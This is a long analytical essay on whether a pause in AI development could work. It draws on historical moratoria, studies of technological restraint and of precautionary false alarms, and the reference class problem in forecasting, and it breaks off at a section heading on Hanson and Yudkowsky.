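Another reader expected the pause to end by itself. As the ability to build AI spread to the laxest countries, governments would feel forced to resume to stay competitive. The test moratorium ended this way. If the reader is right, supporters can take little comfort, because the pause would fail dangerously instead of lasting too long.

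One objection to Barnett's arithmetic is that if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, fewer people would buy them, and chipmakers would lose the revenue they need to keep lowering prices. The decades-long slump in American reactor construction lends this some support, since ordinary agencies and bad economics held the industry back without a police state. The comparison is limited, though, because a reactor is a huge building and, unlike software, can't be copied onto a laptop.

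The longest exchange was about what a pause is for. One commenter wanted permanent, strict limits on dangerous systems, with exceptions for any that experts found safe, and called it foolhardy to refuse to build a "stop button" merely because it might not be needed. Barnett was willing to consider good permanent rules and suggested licences and compulsory insurance, but he objected to calling such rules a pause because the 2023 letter had asked developers to stop. Their positions were closer than they sounded, but they still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was.

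### Does progress jump after a halt?

Belrose warned that developers could make a sudden leap after a pause by using better chips developed in the meantime. Barnett thought fear of this leap could prolong a pause, because governments would hesitate to end it.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched several hundred graphs of other technologies' cost or performance for this pattern of steady progress, a stop with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until the Second World War interrupted progress in 1939, then rose little until 1963. During the gap, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could put one in a car, the record rose rapidly, but only for two years, and it didn't quite reach the old trend.

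Other cases fit less well. Fiber-optic cables stalled and then caught up, but the stall came from a technical problem rather than a ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it. A reader suggested warships, which a 1922 treaty limited and the United States built in huge numbers after 1941. But a country at war builds warships anyway, and AI Impacts investigated and judged the data too unreliable to use.

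The group concluded that catching up is uncommon. It suggested that governments rarely lift bans completely, that investors and students move to other fields, and that makers of a key input improve it more slowly when they lose a big customer. All three are plausible for AI, although companies would still buy chips to run their existing models if a pause covered only training. The search is also weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because very few technologies have had a clean stop and restart, which left few chances for a jump to appear.

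The test moratorium was one of those few chances, and something did jump. Figures from the Arms Control Association show how many nuclear tests the world's countries carried out:

| Year | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

The three tests in 1960 were by France, which had not joined the moratorium. Despite the halt, countries exploded 252 bombs from 1959 to 1962, more than the 220 they would have exploded at the 1957 rate. Weapons laboratories had kept designing bombs during the halt, and in October 1961 the Soviet Union set off the largest one ever. The 1958 figure was high partly because countries rushed to test before the moratorium began. An AI pause could also cause a rush if governments announced it months ahead.

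The number of explosions doesn't measure the quality of the weapons, so this doesn't refute AI Impacts. But it suggests we should expect a surge when a halt stops only the last step and rivals keep their staff, budgets and reasons to compete, as happened here. A pause on large training runs would be very similar if companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms.

### Why some pauses ended

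The gene-splicing moratorium had several advantages. It covered two types of experiments and depended on a small community that relied mostly on one funder. Its members had a task to complete and had said what would allow them to resume. The flu pauses of 2012 and 2014 shared most of these features, and both ended, though late.

Germany's moratorium shared several of these features. It covered a few reactors, one government controlled it, and experts had a review to complete. But it had no agreed condition for restarting. The nuclear test moratorium also lacked one, because the superpowers never settled how much inspection would be enough. Europe's halt on GM crops was much broader and involved many governments, but it had a clear condition for ending, and imports resumed soon after the EU met it. The government shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 over one reported weakness, and they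 were available again nineteen days later.

The condition for ending a moratorium may matter less than who decides whether it has been met. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to resume their work, so they looked for a way to do it. Merkel's party faced upcoming state elections in which nuclear power was a major issue, and it had little reason to look for a way to end its moratorium. The 2025 funding suspension also has a clear condition, but the officials who must meet it lose nothing by being late.

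This evidence is weak because four features that a moratorium can have or lack make sixteen combinations, and there are only seven cases, three of them about the same kind of research. Anyone who chooses the features after learning how each case ended can find some that fit. Famous moratoria may also be unusual, since people tend to forget a halt that ended quietly and on time. The cases are enough reason to recommend writing down what would end a pause, and who decides, before it starts, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that an AI pause would end.

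The 2023 letter calling for an AI pause had a date and a task, but it didn't say who would judge the safety protocols. The superintelligence statement instead requires scientific consensus and public support, which no institution can certify.

### Stopping before the technology exists

Scientists have already set conditions for going ahead with heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants would inherit. *Trust in Science* compares the debate to the one about recombinant DNA, because in both cases informal discussions led to a published call for a halt and then to a large conference. The genome editing conference, in December 2015, declared it irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and there was broad consensus in society.

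In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. After his announcement, Eric Lander, Paul Berg and 16 others proposed a firmer moratorium for a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments didn't adopt it. In May 2025 three organizations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year halt, while some American startups were raising money to work on embryo editing.

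The United States has something closer to a real moratorium. Since late 2015, a clause in the annual spending law has stopped the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause expires every year unless Congress renews it, which Congress keeps doing. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider a ban, if renewing it is easier than defending a decision to let it lapse.

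Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Its proteins are built from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that few natural predators could digest it, so it could spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants. They thought that building one was probably at least a decade away, and that nobody should try without compelling evidence that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped.

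Support for a moratorium on creating mirror organisms grew quickly. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the subject, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. A footnote in the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 includes creating mirror organisms in the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't pay for it. The policy does not forbid designing organisms purely on a computer, and it cannot stop a privately funded laboratory from creating them.

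Halting work on mirror bacteria this early means giving up little, because nobody sells them, no patients are waiting for them, and only a few laboratories could make progress toward one. The halt may also be permanent, because the most direct way to learn whether a mirror bacterium is dangerous is to make it. Barnett's argument applies here almost exactly, but hardly anyone minds because so little would be lost. Stopping at superintelligence would mean giving up much more, because companies already sell the systems that lead toward it.

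Scientists still disagree about how close research should get to creating a mirror cell. Mirror-image proteins are harmless by themselves and could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell, would make them much easier to produce but would also bring a living mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China who has built some of the largest mirror-image molecules, wants that research to continue. Some signatories of the warning would stop before building a mirror ribosome.

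## How often have technologies been held back, and how often were the warnings right?

Abandoned technologies are easy to forget, so it is hard to work out how often societies hold one back. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, for example, historians in 2100 may not think to list it among the technologies people gave up.

Arguments about a pause depend on two rates, and each needs a numerator and a denominator:

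- **Restraint.** Count the technologies that people could have built and had good reason to want, but held back. Divide by all the technologies that they could have built and had good reason to want. This is evidence about whether a pause is feasible.
- **True warnings.** Count the serious warnings about technology that turned out to be right, and divide by all the serious warnings. This is evidence about whether a pause is needed.

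Nobody has a reliable figure for either, though people often argue as if they did.

### Technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, collected examples of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some are long delays. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others are projects that governments dropped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early attempt at something like the internet. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

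The reasons for restraint were just as mixed, and included cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaties and fear of the risks. Maas thought that moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure had been decisive in only a few cases.

The kind of restraint that matters for a pause is a decision not to develop or deploy something feasible and attractive, and many of Maas's examples don't involve one. Nobody decided against the flying shuttle. Teller's bomb had little military use, since ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city. Some other examples are weaker than they look. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but farmers there kept using guns to protect their crops. He also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio messages off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The United States put the needles up in 1963 and they worked, but it dropped the idea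 because communications satellites were better.

For one item on his list, nuclear weapons, we can estimate how often countries showed restraint. Countries pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Ten countries have built a bomb (the nine that have one today and South Africa, which dismantled its own), so the rate of restraint was between 68% and 74%. That is an impressive rate for individual countries, but the bomb was still built. An AI pause meant to prevent extinction would need nearly every capable country to show restraint, and in the nuclear case more than a quarter of them did not.

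Maas called the essay a work in progress and thought it should make people less pessimistic about restraint, though not highly optimistic. He also warned that the count in his list might be low, because he could include only publicly documented cases.

### Two expensive refusals

AI Impacts set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. To qualify, somebody must have been able to expect substantial value from a technology and have passed it up because of harm that would fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked promising ones to study in detail. By October 2023 they had investigated three, which they listed in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* with rough estimates of the value forgone:

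| Technology | Value forgone | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Large countries and international bodies |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Some countries |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone | Drug companies and ethics boards |

Another dozen or so candidates, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, had not yet been investigated. The list proves that people sometimes resist technological temptations, but it does not give a rate, because researchers went looking for such cases and nobody counted the temptations people gave in to.

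In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose a much smaller number of volunteers to the disease, which can give an answer in two months. Researchers have done this for dozens of diseases, including malaria, cholera and typhoid. In 2020, some 38,000 people volunteered for COVID-19 challenge trials, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) puts much of the blame on the incentives of the ethics boards that approve American medical research. Like the FDA, these boards have more reason to fear a bad approval than a needless delay, and researchers cannot appeal their decisions.

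AI Impacts assumed that challenge trials would have produced vaccines two months sooner. It started from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there over 25 months. Two months is 8% of that period, which corresponds to about $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives. Comparing American deaths in the year before vaccines with those in the year after gives a much lower figure of about 20,000 lives.

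Even the two months are doubtful. Before a challenge trial, researchers must grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that makes volunteers only mildly ill. AI Impacts says this takes at least eight months, but it assumed a trial starting in July 2020, which would have required preparations to begin by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. If researchers had started in mid-January, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code, they would have had results in about mid-November. Pfizer announced the results of its ordinary trial on 9 November. To save much time, researchers would have had to skip the preparation and expose volunteers directly to sick people, which AI Impacts called very speculative, or prepare for such trials before the pandemic.

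Geoengineering is a better example of a technology being held back. Aircraft would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, cooling the planet as large volcanic eruptions do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the global benefit. Side effects such as lower solar power output might cost another $100 billion a year. Nobody has built a suitable fleet of aircraft, but a rich country probably could.

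Opponents stopped geoengineering at an early stage. Until 2006 even writing about it was taboo, and scientists published one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Experiments were harder to start because most climate scientists opposed the idea, funding agencies followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against individual projects. Researchers tried to arrange two outdoor experiments after 2010 and had to give up both. Scientists therefore could not collect the outdoor evidence about risks that governments required before they would use geoengineering. This restraint may be ending, since in 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that included small outdoor experiments.

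In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) considered uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that both cases show strong resistance to temptation. The world might gain trillions of dollars from geoengineering, but AI Impacts thought a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, a hundred to a thousand times less. AI Impacts also thought that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by finishing a vaccine two months early. Korzekwa was less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly and the companies could sell the same doses later.

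### Is AI too tempting to resist?

Sceptics think these cases are irrelevant because none offered anything like the gains from advanced AI. A government that cancels a nuclear plant can burn gas instead, but one that gives up advanced AI might let a rival overtake it in science, industry and war at once. The reader who offered to bet $1,000 under Belrose's essay made much the same argument when he asked for an example of a ban on something "very powerful and immediately useful".

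A defender of restraint can reply that the harm is different too. Resisted temptations, as AI Impacts defines them, involve harm to other people. A company that believed AI might kill everyone, including its developers, would have a selfish reason to stop as well as a moral one. The gains would be enormous only if the technology were safe enough for people to benefit from it.

This is a good reply about developers who share the fear, but developers disagree about the danger, and the one who worries least is the most likely to go ahead. AI also earns money throughout its development. Maas noticed that governments had found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time, might fail and earned nothing along the way. They also found it easier when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He thought AI mostly lacked these features, though the public's attitude has since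 changed. After the November 2026 elections, The Business Times listed growing public concern among the reasons Congress might pass safety laws.

Some of the people with the most to gain are now asking for limits. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that there should be limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about how much Anthropic gave up. But if six weeks is a major sacrifice, companies are unlikely to accept a pause of several years unless their competitors have to do the same.

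### Does the shutdown of Fable prove that a pause is possible?

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, drew on a precedent from AI itself in *Trump’s Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (2026). The US government had shut down Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models two weeks earlier, and Krueger took this as proof that governments could agree to a moratorium. He was inferring what governments could do together from one government's power over one company.

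The shutdown was easy to order, and it shows that the American government has a means of halting a powerful model. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that the Commerce Department needed only a private letter and an existing rule under which giving a foreigner access to a technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States.

The US government stopped people from using two finished models but did not stop anyone from training a new one. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to the company's statement in Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners, so a company that checked citizenship could have kept serving them. A moratorium also has to cover companies that the United States does not control.

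The episode also ended after less than three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, concluded that the restriction was difficult to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. This is a serious objection to stopping one company, but a weaker one to Krueger's proposal that everyone stop, because a general moratorium would leave fewer alternatives. Competition may not have been the only reason the controls ended, since Anthropic had also agreed to add safeguards before the government lifted them. Krueger has shown that one part of a pause is possible, but the episode did not test the difficult part, which is agreement between rival countries.

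### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Warnings are easier to find than abandoned technologies because people who issue warnings want attention. Critics of regulation have made long lists of warnings they think were wrong. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of these cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, and judged that only four were genuine false alarms. The chapter updates a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

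They gathered the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few works supplied most of them, among them the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. To count as a genuine false alarm, a case had to pass two tests:

1. Regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
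2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

For the second test, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and on individual studies only if there was nothing else. If expert bodies disagreed and nobody could explain why, the case usually failed.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
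|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The problem was a trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The most harmful of the four genuine false alarms began in January 1976, when soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the flu never came back. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the program because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

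Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. They have a point, because if there had been even a 5% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918, heeding the warning and vaccinating everyone could have been sensible. At those odds, the warning would still have proved false 19 times out of 20, and the decision would have looked foolish afterwards.

Swine flu is also a strange precedent for a pause, because the government rushed a technology out instead of holding it back. In another of the four cases, the Department of Agriculture wrongly expected a disease to ruin the corn harvest and planted more corn. Only the other two restricted a product. From 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a process that does not seem to matter in people. The closest of the four to a pause was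 the delay in approving food irradiation. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to sterilize canned bacon with radiation after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and it then approved almost no new uses until the 1980s. When it reviewed more than 400 animal studies, it found only five good enough to support a conclusion about safety on their own.

### What four out of 88 means

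The four cases are about 5% of the 88 accusations of overregulation that the researchers found, not 5% of all precautionary rules. To learn how often regulators overreact, researchers would have to start with every precautionary rule, including the many that no critic has complained about, and find out which were needed.

The 5% also depends on how the 32 unsettled cases are counted. Together with the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, they make 64 cases in which the question was whether the hazard existed. The share of false alarms could be anywhere from 6%, if every unsettled risk is real, to 56%, if none is. Hansen and Tickner in effect gave precaution the benefit of the doubt by not counting unsettled cases against it, but a critic could just as easily choose the opposite default.

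Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, liked the idea of the study but thought it labelled many uncertain risks as real. He objected that it accepted regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true, treated statistical associations between a substance and a disease as proof of causation, and even counted a company's contamination of its own product as evidence of a real risk. Researchers using such criteria, he wrote, could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

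The list gives him some support. It counts monosodium glutamate, a flavoring that American and European regulators allow in food, as a real risk, and it leaves genetically modified organisms unsettled. The first test also excludes some harmful mistakes. The makers of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits that blamed it for birth defects. Studies did not support the claim, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. American women went without the drug for thirty years, but the case counts as an "unregulated alarm" because no regulator had banned it.

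Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list to make that possible. They also pointed to evidence that some companies had deliberately spread doubt about real hazards. But Tickner was not neutral either, since he had signed the Wingspread Statement in favor of strong precaution. The review is good evidence that critics of regulation use many bad examples, but neither it nor the 34 case studies the European Environment Agency published alongside it justify the chapter's larger conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. According to the agency, only five of those studies describe precautionary action, but it chose the cases to teach lessons about late action and did not draw a sample.

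### Twenty-six alarms, supposedly all false

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, reached nearly the opposite result in *The Global Warming Alarm*. They wanted to predict how the alarm over climate change would turn out, so they searched the literature and asked experts for similar episodes. They got 71 suggestions and kept the 26 that met three conditions:

- Somebody had forecast a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment.
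- Experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast.
- There were calls for strong action.

They judged that none of the 26 alarming forecasts was accurate, and concluded that this one would fail too.

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but thought the execution looked "disturbingly flawed" (Gelman, 2013). The 26 supposedly false alarms include the warnings that asbestos causes lung disease and that leaded petrol damages the brain. Green explained in The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, that an alarm counted as false if it was completely wrong, or if the remedies did much more harm than the supposed problem. So a correct warning can be counted as false because a government responded badly.

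Whether a warning counts as right can depend on how it is judged. Green and Armstrong list mercury in fish as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) sets out Green's case that the forecast was extrapolated from the effects of high doses and frightened mothers away from a healthy food. Large doses of mercury certainly damage developing brains, but eating fish is usually good for pregnant women. Someone judging whether the hazard was real will therefore call the warning right, while someone judging the advice about eating fish may call it wrong.

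Even if the score of zero out of 26 were correct, it would not show that true warnings are too rare to act on. If 11% of such warnings were true, a random sample of 26 would contain no true ones about 5% of the time. By the threshold given earlier, an 11% chance of disaster is enough to justify waiting if missing the hazard is a little over eight times as bad as a false alarm. The method also did badly in one test, because the world kept warming after Green and Armstrong made their forecast, and in 2024 it was about 1.5°C warmer than before industrialization.

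### A fairer way to choose the warnings

Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about false alarms, and Green and Armstrong had a result they wanted to predict. The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided some of the problems these starting points caused. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had already listed, and used evidence from the following decades to judge which warnings had been right. The cases included thalidomide, asbestos, cyclamates and X-rays, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*

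Mazur could not pick cases to suit his conclusion, and he waited long enough for the evidence to come in. He found that the source of a warning was the best clue to whether it was true. Warnings that the press got from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners. By that test, warnings about AI from Hinton and Bengio deserve more attention than most. But the scientists in Mazur's sample were usually reporting measurements of a product already in use, and nobody can measure the effects of a superintelligence that does not exist. His sample is also small and leaves out warnings that never became public controversies.

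### Which way the errors push

Selection bias affects all these counts, but not always in the same direction.

Abandoned technologies leave few traces, which makes restraint look rarer than it is and a pause look less feasible. A weapon that an army considers and drops may appear only in a footnote, while everyone knows about the atomic bomb. Maas adds that people often explain restraint away by assuming that the technology would never have worked. But secrecy can also hide failures of restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, so for years a count of successful bans would have wrongly included that treaty.

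Averted disasters look like false alarms. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing substances in the body. Banning nitrites would have risked botulism, so American regulators made producers use less and add vitamin C or a similar chemical. Within a year nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of the cancer-causing substances. Two decades later nitrites appeared on a list of great unfounded scares. Suppose that six out of ten warnings are true and that governments prevent four of the six disasters. Anyone who counts disasters will conclude that only two of the ten warnings were right. This bias makes warnings look less reliable than they are, and so weakens the case for a pause.

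A false warning can also be mistaken for a correct one. If a government heeds it and nothing bad happens, officials can claim to have prevented a disaster. If the world paused AI for ten years and survived, the survival alone would not show whether the pause had been necessary. Supporters would say that it had worked, and opponents would say that it had been unnecessary.

Few people remember the warning behind a dull safety rule that works, but they remember famous panics. The cranberry scare of 1959 and the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, appear in one book after another. Relying on memory or on lists of scares therefore makes warnings seem less often right than they are. Lists of neglected warnings, like the European agency's, have the opposite effect.

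The last bias applies only to extinction. Nobody who forecast human extinction can have been proved right, because nobody would be left to record it. If ten dangerous technologies each had a 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would look back on what seemed to be ten false alarms. They would see the same record if every technology had been safe. The record therefore makes extinction warnings look less credible than they should. This bias does not show that any particular warning is true, and it does not excuse failed forecasts of smaller disasters, such as the famines predicted for the 1970s that did not happen.

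Smaller forecasts about AI can already be checked, but critics sometimes check a different forecast from the one that was made. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) points out that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. The article adds that "GPT-2 didn't destroy civilization," but OpenAI had not said that it would. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 but a good warning about language models in general, because people now use GPT-2's successors for fake news, impersonation and spam.

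## How should a reference class be chosen?

Suppose a historian recorded every serious warning about technology and whether it was right. Anyone using the record to judge the warnings about AI would still have to decide which past warnings to compare them with. All warnings, warnings from scientists and warnings of extinction would probably have been right at different rates, and the warnings about AI belong to all three groups.

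The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many classes, an outcome can have a different base rate in each, and the mathematics of probability does not determine which rate to use. Someone has to choose a class before the mathematics is useful.

### Should John Smith go to Madeira?

The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. If John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, the prediction of whether Madeira will help or harm him depends on which class is used.

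Venn's two figures are compatible, but they don't show whether Madeira would help Smith. If English people with consumption make up less than a tenth of each group, Madeira could help all of them or none of them, and both figures would still be true. Smith's doctor needs data on English people with consumption, but there isn't any.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 that we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is often good advice. An insurer with plenty of data on 30-year-old drivers in Leeds should prefer it to data on all drivers. But the rule doesn't help John Smith, because neither "English" nor "consumptive" is narrower than the other. Reichenbach saw this difficulty and thought such cases called for more data. He also left open how many cases make statistics reliable. And a narrower class isn't always more relevant, since the doctor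 could narrow "people with consumption" to "people with consumption called John" and learn nothing. If the doctor keeps narrowing, the class eventually contains only Smith, and it has no outcomes to count because he hasn't gone to Madeira yet.

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is, but Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that a better definition would not remove the problem. If a probability is a frequency, somebody has to choose which cases to count. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, somebody has to choose which features define the set-up. If it is a share of equally possible outcomes, or the support that evidence gives to a claim, somebody has to choose the outcomes or the evidence. People who define probability as degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any beliefs that are consistent with one another,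 but this doesn't help Smith, whose doctor could then believe that the chance of harm is 10% or 90%.

Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. Smith, for example, has one chance of harm given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, but no chance of harm independent of any such condition. His doctor still doesn't know which of these probabilities to act on. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that changing the definition of probability doesn't solve the problem, and that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain people's beliefs. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things people construct with models and denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. Even on that view, a government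 deciding whether to pause AI still has to choose a model.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A company has developed a new household device. It is a consumer technology, governments have restricted it after warnings, and its makers have warned that it could cause a catastrophe. A forecaster who wants to know the chance of a disaster finds three lists of past cases.

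| Invented class | Cases | Disasters | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New consumer technologies | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Technologies restricted after warnings | 50 | 5 | 10% | 3% to 22% |
| Technologies whose makers warned of catastrophe | 4 | 2 | 50% | 7% to 93% |

The interval is roughly the range of underlying rates that could easily have produced the count. With four cases, that range includes almost any rate. If a historian decides that one of the two disasters in the smallest class had another cause, the rate drops from 50% to 25%. The same correction in the largest class lowers the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

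The largest class gives the most precise estimate, but most of its members are products like hair dryers and headphones, so the estimate mostly describes them. The forecaster could narrow the class to products that run on electricity, then to those that connect to the internet, and so on. If each step halves the list, five steps reduce about 200 cases to about six. Those six are more like the new device, but they are too few to show much. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases, so narrowing the class to make it more relevant greatly reduces precision.

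Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle this either. Governments have restricted pesticides and weapons as well as consumer goods, so the class of restricted technologies overlaps with the class of consumer technologies but isn't a subset of it.

A bigger sample also wouldn't correct for the disasters that some of the restrictions in the restricted class presumably averted. Without those restrictions, the rate would probably be higher than 10%.

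Someone who thinks a missed disaster is 20 times as bad as a false alarm would wait if the chance of disaster were above about 5%. They would release the device if they used the first class and hold it back if they used either of the others, so the choice of class can determine the decision before anyone has examined the device.

### Why the outside view works for building projects

Much of the outside view's reputation comes from research on planning. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curriculums, how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Although he had already known this, his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, and the team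 ended up taking eight years.

Experiments have found the same thing with smaller tasks. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the outside view was much more likely to be realistic than the inside view if people applied both with equal skill.

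Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned this into a method for public works. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, had data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries. On average rail projects cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more and roads 20% more. He blamed optimism, and also planners who deliberately gave low figures to get their projects approved. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) sets out the remedy, called reference class forecasting, in three steps:

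1. Choose a relevant class of past projects.
2. Find out how their results were distributed, using enough cases to be statistically meaningful.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution.

One of the first uses of the outside view was to estimate the cost of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Planners thought it would cost £255 million before any allowance for surprises. Based on earlier rail projects, they needed to add 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. The city later combined the line with another, built only part of the result and spent £776 million. The two schemes aren't strictly comparable, but the final cost doesn't suggest that the £400 million estimate was too high.

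Flyvbjerg also warns against "uniqueness bias", the habit of seeing one's own project as more singular than it is. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others, and suggests that this is because they think they have nothing to learn from other projects. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that managers admit to this belief surprisingly readily. The link with poor performance is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that AI is like nothing before it. But some projects really are unusual, and those may go badly because they are harder rather than because of what their managers believe.

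Projects are well suited to the method because there are hundreds of them, their costs are easy to measure, and they go wrong for similar reasons. The usual direction of error is also known, since planners nearly always underestimate delay and expense. *The Outside View isn't magic* calls the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, an almost perfect example of the outside view's strength.

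Unprecedented technologies have none of these advantages. There are no past superintelligent systems to compare, and people disagree about whether forecasters of AI disaster tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Flyvbjerg's evidence shows that the method works when there is a good reference class, but it is much weaker evidence that using a poor class is better than thinking about the details of the case.

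### Hanson, Yudkowsky and reference class tennis

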